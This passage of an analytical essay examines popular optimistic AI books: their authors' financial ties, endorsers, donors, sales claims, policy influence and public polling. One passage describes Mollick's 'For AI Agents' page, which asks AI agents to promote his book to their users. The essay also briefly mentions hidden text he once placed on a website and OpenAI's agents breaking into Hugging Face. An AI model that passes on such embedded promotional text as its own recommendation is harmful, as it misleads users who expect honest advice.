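In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström discusses Bostrom's timing paper together with one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He treats both as arguments for speeding AI up, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, writes that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone over whether Häggström himself will live to 65. Bostrom could answer that he recommends a pause before release and endorses no policy. But he also finds many cases in which developers should reach AGI sooner than they otherwise would, and companies that want to hurry will find that advice much easier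 to follow than the advice to pause.

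## Do the authors profit from the companies they praise?

Some of them do. Hoffman has invested in several AI companies, and Diamandis helps run a fund that invests in new technology, so both could profit if investors come to share their optimism. Google hired Kurzweil, and Kass used to work for OpenAI. Khan heads a charity that relies on help from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Mollick and Bostrom appear to take no money from AI companies, though both benefit when people think AI matters.

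### Hoffman's investments and board seats

Hoffman himself discloses most of the financial ties described here. In the introduction to *Superagency*, which Griscom reprinted, he writes that he gave money to OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015. He led the first investment in its for-profit arm in 2019 and sat on its board from then until early 2023. He joined Microsoft's board in 2017. In 2022 he and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection AI, which makes a chatbot called Pi. He also invests in AI through the venture capital firm Greylock. Fortune (2025) estimated his wealth at $2.6 billion.

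Some of Reid Hoffman's roles conflicted. In March 2023 he announced that he was leaving OpenAI's board because Greylock was funding companies that paid for OpenAI's tools. He said leaving would deal with any "downstream potential issues", according to a Reuters story in Malay Mail (2023). Less than two weeks later, he announced *Impromptu*, the book he had written with OpenAI's GPT-4.

Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) gives a different account, citing unnamed sources who said that Sam Altman had insisted on the departure and that Hoffman resented it. This account deserves some caution because it appeared two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, when many people around the company had reasons to brief journalists. But even by Hoffman's own account, the conflict of interest was serious enough for him to give up the seat.

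Hoffman kept his seat on Microsoft's board while Microsoft was selling its Copilot assistants in competition with Inflection, which he had co-founded. Meyer (2023) reported that experts on corporate governance thought some powerful technology company directors should step down over conflicts like this. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff, and reportedly agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Hoffman said that Inflection's investors would do well from the deal. His introduction to *Superagency*, published in January 2025, describes Inflection and Pi but doesn't mention the deal.

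Reid Hoffman has taken on more financial interests in AI since he wrote the book. He launched Manas AI, which aims to speed up the discovery of cancer drugs, on the day in January 2025 that he presented the book at Wharton, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX is 'not an AI company'* that by June 2026 he was an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

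### Kurzweil, Kass, Khan and Diamandis

Google hired Kurzweil in December 2012. His salary can't explain his best-known forecast, because he had predicted human-level AI by 2029 in a book published thirteen years earlier. His health forecasts are more closely related to his other business interests. He co-founded a company that sold longevity supplements and has long been a director of United Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. In 2026 he also became an adviser to Subsense, the brain-interface startup. But money may not be his strongest motive for the health forecasts. He is 78, so he has a personal reason to hope he is right that people will live much longer.

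Kass was OpenAI's head of go-to-market, in charge of selling its products. He now advises companies on AI and gives talks, and he presents his old job as a qualification. Having held that job doesn't show whether he owns OpenAI shares, which could be worth a lot of money.

Khan works for a nonprofit, so he has no shares in Khan Academy to sell, but he does get help from AI companies. He says in his book that OpenAI offered him an early version of GPT-4. Readers could not have known about Microsoft's help when the book came out in May 2024, because the company announced it a week later. THE Journal's *Microsoft, Khan Academy Partner to Make Khanmigo Teaching Tool Free* (2024) explains that teachers had been paying $4 a month for Khanmigo to cover the cost of running the language models. Microsoft donated the computing, and Khan Academy made the tool free to teachers.

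In return, according to Microsoft's announcement, Khan Academy would supply maths problems with worked answers to help develop tutoring with Microsoft's small Phi-3 models, and would report on how well the models performed. It would not share its users' data for training. The two also planned to put more Khan Academy lessons into Microsoft's products for schools.

In January 2026, Gomes (2026) announced in *Collaborating with Khan Academy to build the best AI tools for learners* that Google had also become a partner. Later that year, Google's charitable arm supported Khan Academy through a fellowship programme. In Khan Academy's *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice*, Khan calls Google "a tremendous partner" and says that the fellows "supercharged our engineering". Having two big partners makes Khan less dependent on either company but gives him more reason to stay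 on good terms with the industry.

Diamandis co-founded BOLD Capital Partners, a venture fund that invests in the kinds of technology he writes about. He also runs Abundance360, a programme for executives and entrepreneurs that costs thousands of dollars a year. *We Are as Gods* warns readers that technology is changing faster than their brains can follow. Abundance360 sells help with keeping up, so readers who find the book convincing are likely customers.

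### Mollick and Bostrom

In *Ethan Mollick on AI* (Topol and Mollick, 2026), the cardiologist Eric Topol introduces Mollick as someone who tests new models independently and "is not funded by any of the AI companies". A friendly host's description is weaker evidence than an audit, but Mollick shares the byline and could have corrected it.

Mollick does have other ties. He advises organisations and gives paid talks, mostly to audiences who want to know how to use AI. This gives him an interest in AI being important, though not in any one company's success. Developers have also let him try some models before release, and he could lose that access if he upset them. In 2024 he told Knowledge at Wharton that he talks regularly with industry leaders and that their concern about security is not "just a fig leaf", because "They do seem to care when I talk to them." This is weak evidence about how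 their companies will behave, since people can be sincere in conversation and still give way when a competitor is about to release a better model.

Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists no posts at companies. He was a professor at Oxford until 2024, when the university closed his Future of Humanity Institute. He now directs research at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which he founded, and has another book on the way, according to *Media resources and contact information*. He depends on donors, some of whom are very worried about AI.

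### Who wrote the praise on the covers?

Heads of AI companies endorsed several of these books. Simon & Schuster's page for *Superagency* carries praise from ten people, and at least five of them have a formal connection with Hoffman:

| Endorser | Position | Connection with Hoffman |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Chief executive of Microsoft | Hoffman sits on the board that Nadella answers to |
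| Kevin Scott | Chief technology officer of Microsoft | Works for the company Hoffman helps to oversee |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI | Hoffman invested in OpenAI and sat on its board |
| Fei-Fei Li | Co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI | Hoffman gives the institute money and chairs its advisory council |
| Anne-Marie Slaughter | Chief executive of the think tank New America | Hoffman sits on its board |

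Brockman and Li mention their connections in what they wrote, but Nadella doesn't. He predicts that workers will rely on AI agents as "trustworthy tools", and Microsoft sells such agents.

The optimists also endorse one another. Kurzweil and Hoffman both praise *We Are as Gods* on Kotler's page for the book, along with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Anousheh Ansari, who runs the XPRIZE Foundation that Diamandis started. On Penguin Random House's page for *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, calls him "the greatest oracle of our digital age". Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, and Vint Cerf, a vice president of Google, also praise the book.

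This isn't improper, since publishers ask for endorsements and authors turn to people they know. But readers may take ten famous names for ten separate judgments, when many of the endorsers work together, fund one another and already agreed. The most informative endorsement of *Superagency* is Harari's, because it includes some disagreement.

### What a financial tie can show

Medicine has the best evidence on whether money affects what people conclude. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions 34% more often. If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 80 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The usual checks on a study's methods did not explain the gap. A company can run a sound trial and still compare its product with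 a weak treatment.

Popular books are more like review articles than trials, because the author chooses which evidence to include. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero looked at 106 reviews of research on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 reached that conclusion, although their authors could read the same studies.

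Neither result gives a figure for books about AI. We also can't learn much from counting ties among these nine books, because they were chosen only for their optimism. A proper test would compare authors who had investments with those who did not, across every popular book on AI. It would also have to allow for people who invested because they were already optimistic.

An author's financial tie to an AI company makes their optimism weaker evidence that AI will turn out well, but it doesn't make it evidence that AI will turn out badly. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. An independent expert would predict a good outcome 80% of the time if AI were going to turn out well and 20% of the time if it weren't, so hearing that prediction should raise the reader's confidence in a good outcome from 50% to 80%. An investor might make the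 same prediction 90% of the time in the good case and 60% in the bad one, so hearing it from them should raise the reader's confidence only to 60%.

These concerns don't apply to arguments that readers can check for themselves. If Hoffman says that users find faults that laboratories miss, his shares don't affect whether that is true. But they are a reason to look for what he left out. Khan's book, for example, quoted the gains of the students who practised most without mentioning how few they were.

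### Checking claims against interests

In the June 2026 interview that Lichtenberg reported, Hoffman said there was "a lot of room" for both OpenAI and Anthropic to "win incredibly". He has invested in both, so he stands to profit if they do. He argued that they serve different markets, with Anthropic strong in writing code and moving into design and law, while ChatGPT works more like a search engine for consumers. But he also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding product, deserves more attention than it gets, and Codex competes directly with Anthropic in coding. Both companies could still do very well, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have in cloud computing, but Hoffman's argument doesn't show that they will.

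By contrast, he called Elon Musk's xAI, which competes with both companies, "a complete train wreck". That criticism also serves his financial interest, but it has better support, since all eleven of Musk's original co-founders at xAI had left by May. In the same interview, he criticised the US government for an order that made Anthropic withdraw two models, calling its approach "autocratic willy-nilly". Cybersecurity experts had widely criticised the order as disproportionate. An investor's stake matters less when people without one reach the same conclusion from the evidence.

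Khan admitted that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for many students, even though his organisation sells it to schools. Because the admission went against his interest, it is more credible than his earlier promises, and the Tennessee trial later supported it. But he had a redesigned version to offer, which made it easier to criticise the old one.

It isn't always obvious which claims serve an author's financial interests. Hoffman's warning about open-weight models and anthrax could benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, even though it looks like a damaging concession from an optimist. Both companies make most of their money by selling access to models whose weights they keep secret, and rules against publishing powerful models would hold back some of their cheapest competitors. That doesn't make the danger from anthrax any smaller, and people with no investments in these companies worry about it too.

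### People who warn of catastrophe have donors too

Yudkowsky and Soares have a bestseller to sell and work for an institute that depends on donations, mostly from people who share their fears. If they decided that AI was safe, they would have to tell those donors that the institute had lost its main purpose.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who signed the 2023 pause letter, is one of the largest donors in the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.3 million in grants that twelve evaluators recommended he make. About a fifth of that was for organisations prominent in the debate over the dangers of AI.

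| Organisation | Known here for | Recommended grant |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | The *AI 2027* scenario | $2,035,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Employing Yudkowsky and Soares | $1,607,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Running the forum LessWrong | $1,311,000 |
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | The 2023 statement on extinction | $1,061,000 |
| METR | Investigating the Hugging Face attack | $548,000 |
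| Center for Humane Technology | Raskin's debate with Hoffman | $468,000 |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | Bostrom's current institute | $60,000 |

Soares and Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were among the evaluators. That looks like a conflict of interest, but their group of six recommended only $46,000 for the institute. A separate group of three recommended almost all the rest. One of the three chose to remain anonymous, so outsiders can't fully check that person's connections. The institute would receive $1,392,000 of the total only if it raised matching money from other donors.

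Writers outside these organisations who assess the debate can also have ties to them. Scott Alexander, who reviewed *Deep Utopia*, and Benjamin Todd, who found that most forecasters had underestimated AI, both evaluated grants for Tallinn in the previous round, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Critics on the ethics side have similar interests. Alex Hanna, for example, wrote *The AI Con* while working for a research institute that charitable foundations support.

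Tallinn funds people who warn about AI, but he also led the first large investment in Anthropic, in 2021. Some of the money behind the warnings may therefore come from the success of a company that builds AI. Eric Schmidt, who endorsed *We Are as Gods*, invested in the same Anthropic round.

The same checks work on people who warn about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares play down how much developers influence their models, which suits their case and leaves out a good deal of evidence. But their institute told its supporters in 2020 that its main line of research had largely failed, which, like Khan's remark about Khanmigo, was unwelcome news for the people who pay.

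The sums are very unequal, though. Anthropic sold shares worth about $81 billion to the public in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is roughly 2,400 times the total that Tallinn's evaluators recommended in grants. A talented researcher would make far more money by joining an AI company than by warning people about one.

### Do insiders know best?

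Hoffman answers the charge of self-interest in the introduction to *Superagency*. He acknowledges that some people will call his optimism "merely hype" and say his roles give him a lasting incentive to play down the dangers. He replies that he invests because he believes AI can do great good, and that his work has let him see its progress "firsthand". His website also presents his record as an investor and board member as a reason to read the book.

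Hoffman's history gives this reply some support. He was already very rich when he donated to OpenAI in 2015, and it was then a charity with nothing to sell, so greed is a poor explanation for his initial interest. But his investments could still help sustain his belief. If he decided that AI was too dangerous to continue, he would have to tell Microsoft's other directors and the founders he has backed.

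Insiders see models before release, and the heads of AI companies did well in Todd's comparison of forecasts. These are good reasons to listen to their predictions about what AI will soon be able to do, but much weaker reasons to trust them about whether the benefits will exceed the harms. That also depends on politics, wages and how other people use the technology.

Insiders also disagree with one another. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have seen the technology at least as closely as Hoffman has. They wanted the option of slowing it down, although many of them presumably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown.

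## Who read these books, and what did they change?

An author's financial interest matters more if many people read the book and act on it. Several of the nine optimist books became bestsellers, and a few of the authors' terms have spread widely. Laws, school policies and company decisions that came from one of the books are much harder to find. Americans were no more excited about AI in 2025 than they had been before most of the books came out.

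### Who the books were for

Publishers aimed most of these books at people who manage others, run companies or expect AI to change their jobs.

| Book | Main intended readers | Signs of this |
|---|---|---|
| *Impromptu* | Professionals curious about GPT-4 | Separate chapters on education, justice, journalism and other fields |
| *Deep Utopia* | Philosophically minded readers | Lectures, fables and long arguments about value |
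| *Co-Intelligence* | Managers and professionals | Portfolio is Penguin's business imprint |
| *Brave New Words* | Teachers and parents | A subtitle about revolutionizing education |
| *The Singularity Is Nearer* | Technology enthusiasts | A sequel to Kurzweil's 2005 book |
| *Superagency* | Executives, entrepreneurs and policymakers | An argument about how governments should treat new technology |
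| *The Next Renaissance* | Business readers | Wiley publishes many business books, and Kass speaks to companies |
| *We Are as Gods* | Entrepreneurs and overworked leaders | A subtitle promising a "survival guide" |
| *Co-Existence* | Managers, professionals and parents | Questions about the reader's job, company and children's school |

The publicity for Mollick's first book is aimed at many kinds of readers. Random House calls *Co-Intelligence* a "definitive playbook" for working, learning and living with AI. Copy on the bookselling site Booko recommends it to fans of writers as different as Kurzweil and Martin Ford, who is best known for warning that robots will take people's jobs. The same copy claims that ChatGPT reached a billion users within four months, which is far more than it had. The copywriter may have confused users with visits to ChatGPT's site.

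*Superagency* has a less specific audience. The description in IE University's book catalogue recommends it to "changemakers, innovators" and anyone who wants to steer AI towards the common good.

Mollick also asks AI agents to recommend *Co-Existence* to their users, on a page of the book's website called *For AI Agents*. He argues that an AI can achieve more if its user knows how to work with it, and supplies a message for the AI to pass on. He also tells the AI to ask before buying anything.

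The page says it contains "no prompt injections or attempts to manipulate you", and anyone can read it, unlike the hidden text Mollick once put on his old website. But it points out that advice about AI is more convincing from a credible human than from an AI, and tells the agent to "Use that." Someone who asks an assistant for a good book about AI wants to know which is best for them, so an assistant that has just read a sales pitch should say so. Whether the page has sold any copies is unknown.

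### What "bestseller" means

Publishers use the word "bestseller" freely and seldom give a number. Simon & Schuster calls *We Are as Gods* a "National Bestseller" without naming a list or a date. The *Co-Existence* website calls Mollick a "#1 bestselling author" in the summary it supplies to search engines, also without naming a list. The page itself describes *Co-Intelligence* only as an instant *New York Times* bestseller. Topol wrote on 10 November 2026 that *Co-Existence* had made the *Times* list right away, but gave no rank.

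*Superagency* is the book whose sales are easiest to check. Its publisher calls it an "Instant New York Times and USA Today Bestseller" in a description that the bookseller Complete Book reproduces. It went on sale on 28 January 2025. Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025) ranks the 25 best-selling new hardcovers for the week ending 1 February, using figures from BookScan, which tracks most print book sales in the United States. *Superagency* isn't on the list, and the book in 25th place sold 2,822 copies, so *Superagency* probably sold no more than that in the shops BookScan covers.

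Being a business book or having a small publisher doesn't seem to have kept Hoffman's book off the list. A book about the future of work came seventh, with 6,017 copies, and another title from his publisher, Authors Equity, came 13th.

Both claims can still be true. BookScan leaves out e-books and audiobooks, while the *Times* collects its own figures, includes e-books in some lists and publishes a separate monthly list for business books. *Superagency* was also first on Porchlight's *January 2025 Business Bestellers* (2025), and Porchlight sells books in bulk to companies and conferences. A single conference order can therefore count for as much as hundreds of individual purchases in a shop. Such an order gets the book to the right kind of reader, but some of those copies will go unread.

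By comparison, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* entered the *Times* hardcover nonfiction list of 5 October 2025 at number 8, according to The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025). The LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* puts it at number 7 for print and e-books combined.

*Co-Intelligence* has the best evidence of lasting demand. It was on SUCCESS magazine's bestseller list in February 2026, almost two years after publication, although the magazine earns a commission when readers buy through its site. *The Economist* and the *Financial Times* both chose it as a book of the year, according to Penguin Random House's *Ethan Mollick*. Neither Mollick nor his publisher appears to have released a total for copies sold.

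### Courses and company training

Hoffman's publisher says that Wharton and Stanford teach *Superagency*, but names no course. Hoffman presented the book at Wharton the month it came out, and he chairs the advisory council of a Stanford institute, so "taught" could mean anything from a required text to a guest lecture. IE University, in Spain, lists both *Superagency* and *Co-Intelligence* in its catalogue. Students there can get the books, but the listings don't show that any teacher assigned them.

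The clearest example of a large company using one of these books is *Superagency in the Workplace*, a report that the consulting firm McKinsey published in January 2025. It takes the term "superagency" from Hoffman's *Superagency* and credits the book as its inspiration. McKinsey surveyed 3,613 employees and 238 senior executives, and concluded that employees were readier for AI than their leaders thought. Many more managers will have seen the report than would read a book on the philosophy of technology. But McKinsey released it the day the book went on sale, so the firm must have seen the book in advance, and the report is better evidence of Hoffman's connections than of his readers' enthusiasm.

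Companies have also adopted policies that resemble Mollick's advice. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, who runs the online shopping company Shopify, told staff that he expected everyone to use AI routinely, much as Mollick tells readers to invite AI to everything. Lütke also required teams to explain why AI couldn't do a job before they asked to hire someone. That second rule didn't come from Mollick, who wants companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them. Lütke could have taken the first idea from him, but more likely he had watched the tools improve.

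### Which words spread

"Jagged frontier" is the optimists' most successful phrase. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI's performance as "jagged", though Topol exaggerates when he says that everyone has adopted the phrase. According to the book's website, Mollick's research on the frontier has shaped how companies, schools and policymakers think.

*Co-Intelligence* probably deserves little of the credit for the phrase. Mollick and his colleagues put it in the title of their study of consultants in September 2023, and he explained it that month in his newsletter, *One Useful Thing*, more than six months before the book came out. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised a similar term, "jagged intelligence", in 2024, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke of "artificial jagged intelligence" the next year. Anyone who now calls a model jagged may have got the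 word from any of these people.

Mollick helped popularize the phrase "human in the loop" among office workers, but both the phrase and the policy of human oversight are older than his book. Engineers and military planners had used the phrase for decades, and the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, already required human oversight of high-risk systems.

"Bloomer" has caught on least. It appears mostly in interviews with Hoffman and reviews of his book, and Hoffman did not use it in his September 2026 essay. Few people needed a new word for wanting progress with some care, whereas people do need one for the uneven ability they run into every time they use a chatbot.

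### Did officials act on them?

Outsiders can sometimes trace a change in policy to a book. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones for teenagers' poor mental health and asks for specific rules, including phone-free schools and no social media before 16. By October 2025 the book had spent 78 weeks on the *Times* bestseller list. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders sent copies to other governors. South Australian premier Peter Malinauskas has said he began work on an age limit after his wife read the book and told him to do something. Australia's parliament passed a national limit of 16 in November 2024.

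None of the nine optimist books has a public record like that, partly because of what they ask for. Haidt gave politicians a rule they could copy into a bill. Mollick and Kass mainly advise individuals, Bostrom recommends no policy in *Deep Utopia*, and Hoffman and Beato want governments to leave developers free to experiment. If a politician read *Superagency* and decided not to propose a law, there would be no public record of that decision.

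American policy moved in Hoffman's direction soon after his book came out. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would be won by building, not by worrying about safety. But Hoffman is an unlikely source for the Trump administration's ideas, since he is a major donor to the Democrats and helped pay for the writer E. Jean Carroll's lawsuit against Trump. The administration also had advisers from venture capital who had wanted lighter rules for years.

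Hoffman's influence on the Biden administration is easier to believe, but it predates *Superagency* and came from his being a large donor and a co-founder of the AI company Inflection. In July 2023 Inflection was one of seven companies that agreed on voluntary safety commitments with the White House.

The same goes for Khan. Biden met him and other AI experts in San Francisco in June 2023, 11 months before *Brave New Words* came out. By then Khan had given his TED talk, and some schools were already trying Khanmigo. School districts that later bought the chatbot could look at the product and the famous charity behind it, and these explain the purchases better than the book does.

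Of these authors, Bostrom has had the clearest influence, but it came from *Superintelligence*, his warning about AI. Elon Musk recommended the book in August 2014 and said that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Early in 2015, Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. That December they helped found OpenAI, with the stated aim of developing AI safely for everyone's benefit. Both men could have become interested in AI without the book, and Bostrom can't have wanted everything that followed, but both named it in public before they helped found the company. There is no similar evidence of influence for *Deep Utopia*.

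### Has the public become more optimistic?

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Date of survey | Adults surveyed | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
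| Summer 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% | 38% | 10% |

Concern jumped by 14 percentage points between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023, as ChatGPT spread and the pause letter and extinction statement appeared. Only *Impromptu* was out by then. Five more came out over the next two years, and the figures hardly moved.

National surveys can't show whether these books persuaded their readers, because the readers are too small a group. The United States has roughly 265 million adults. If one of these books had a million American readers, which would be a remarkable success, and all of them switched from concern to excitement, the shares of concerned and excited adults would each change by about 0.4 percentage points, less than the margin of error of about 1.6 points in Pew's 2025 survey.

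The surveys are a better test of the optimist case as a whole, which Americans also encountered through company executives, advertisements and AI products. Hoffman expects people to accept AI as they use it. Pew found that the share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in the summer of 2023 to 34% in early 2025. If use reliably reassured people, concern should have fallen over that period, but it stayed almost the same. Individual users may have warmed to AI while others grew more worried, which Pew's totals would not show.

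Answers to a different question were more encouraging for the optimists. In May 2025, Gallup and Bentley University asked about 3,000 American adults whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The share answering "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31%. But 57% chose equal amounts, so opinion moved mainly from pessimism to uncertainty.

Surveys from early 2026 found that people had become less optimistic about AI. In March, 55% of the roughly 1,400 adults surveyed by Quinnipiac University expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% a year earlier. Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation surveyed about 1,600 people aged 14 to 29 and found that the share who felt excited about AI had dropped from 36% to 22% in a year, while the share who felt angry had risen from 22% to 31%. Young people use AI more than older people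 do, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for this change. Both surveys came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

In Pew's 2025 survey, two-thirds of Americans said that AI should play at least a small part in developing new medicines, so Kurzweil's hopes for medicine have a large potential audience. The most common reason people gave for rating AI's risks as high was that it would weaken human skills and relationships, which is close to Mollick's own worry about apprenticeship. Kurzweil's hope that people will do most of their thinking in the cloud sounds much like what many of these respondents fear.

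The public is furthest from Hoffman on regulation. In a 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, four in five preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, to developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The wording favors that answer because it mentions the benefits of rules but not the possible harms of delay, and Hoffman accepts some of the rules people may have had in mind. Even so, if he and Beato hoped to win support for releasing AI first and fixing problems later, they still had many people to persuade.

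Concern about AI varies widely by country. When Pew asked the same question about excitement and concern in 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans were mainly concerned, among the highest shares in the survey, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The books can't explain that difference either, since most of their authors live and promote their work in the United States.

### Can a book change people's minds?

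In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading just five headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Participants answered right after reading, so the experiments didn't measure how long the change lasted. A book might have larger or longer-lasting effects, because it takes hours to read and makes a fuller argument.

A study of a book on another subject gives some idea of how a book might change its readers' views. The University of Pennsylvania chose Michael Pollan's *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a critical account of how Americans produce their food, for a university-wide reading project. Julia Hormes, Paul Rozin and colleagues reported in 2013 that students who had read it differed substantially from those who hadn't, thinking better of organic and local food and trusting food companies less.

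A year later, most of the difference had disappeared, but readers were still more likely to oppose farm subsidies and to believe that the quality of the food supply was declining. The researchers did not assign the book at random, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. The students also read it as part of a shared project, which probably made it more memorable than a book read alone.

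Researchers could test whether optimistic books change readers' views by randomly giving people *Superagency*, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* or a book about something else, then asking them about AI a month and a year later. They would also need to check who had finished the book. Asking people who bought *Superagency* whether it convinced them would reveal very little, because they were probably hopeful about AI already.
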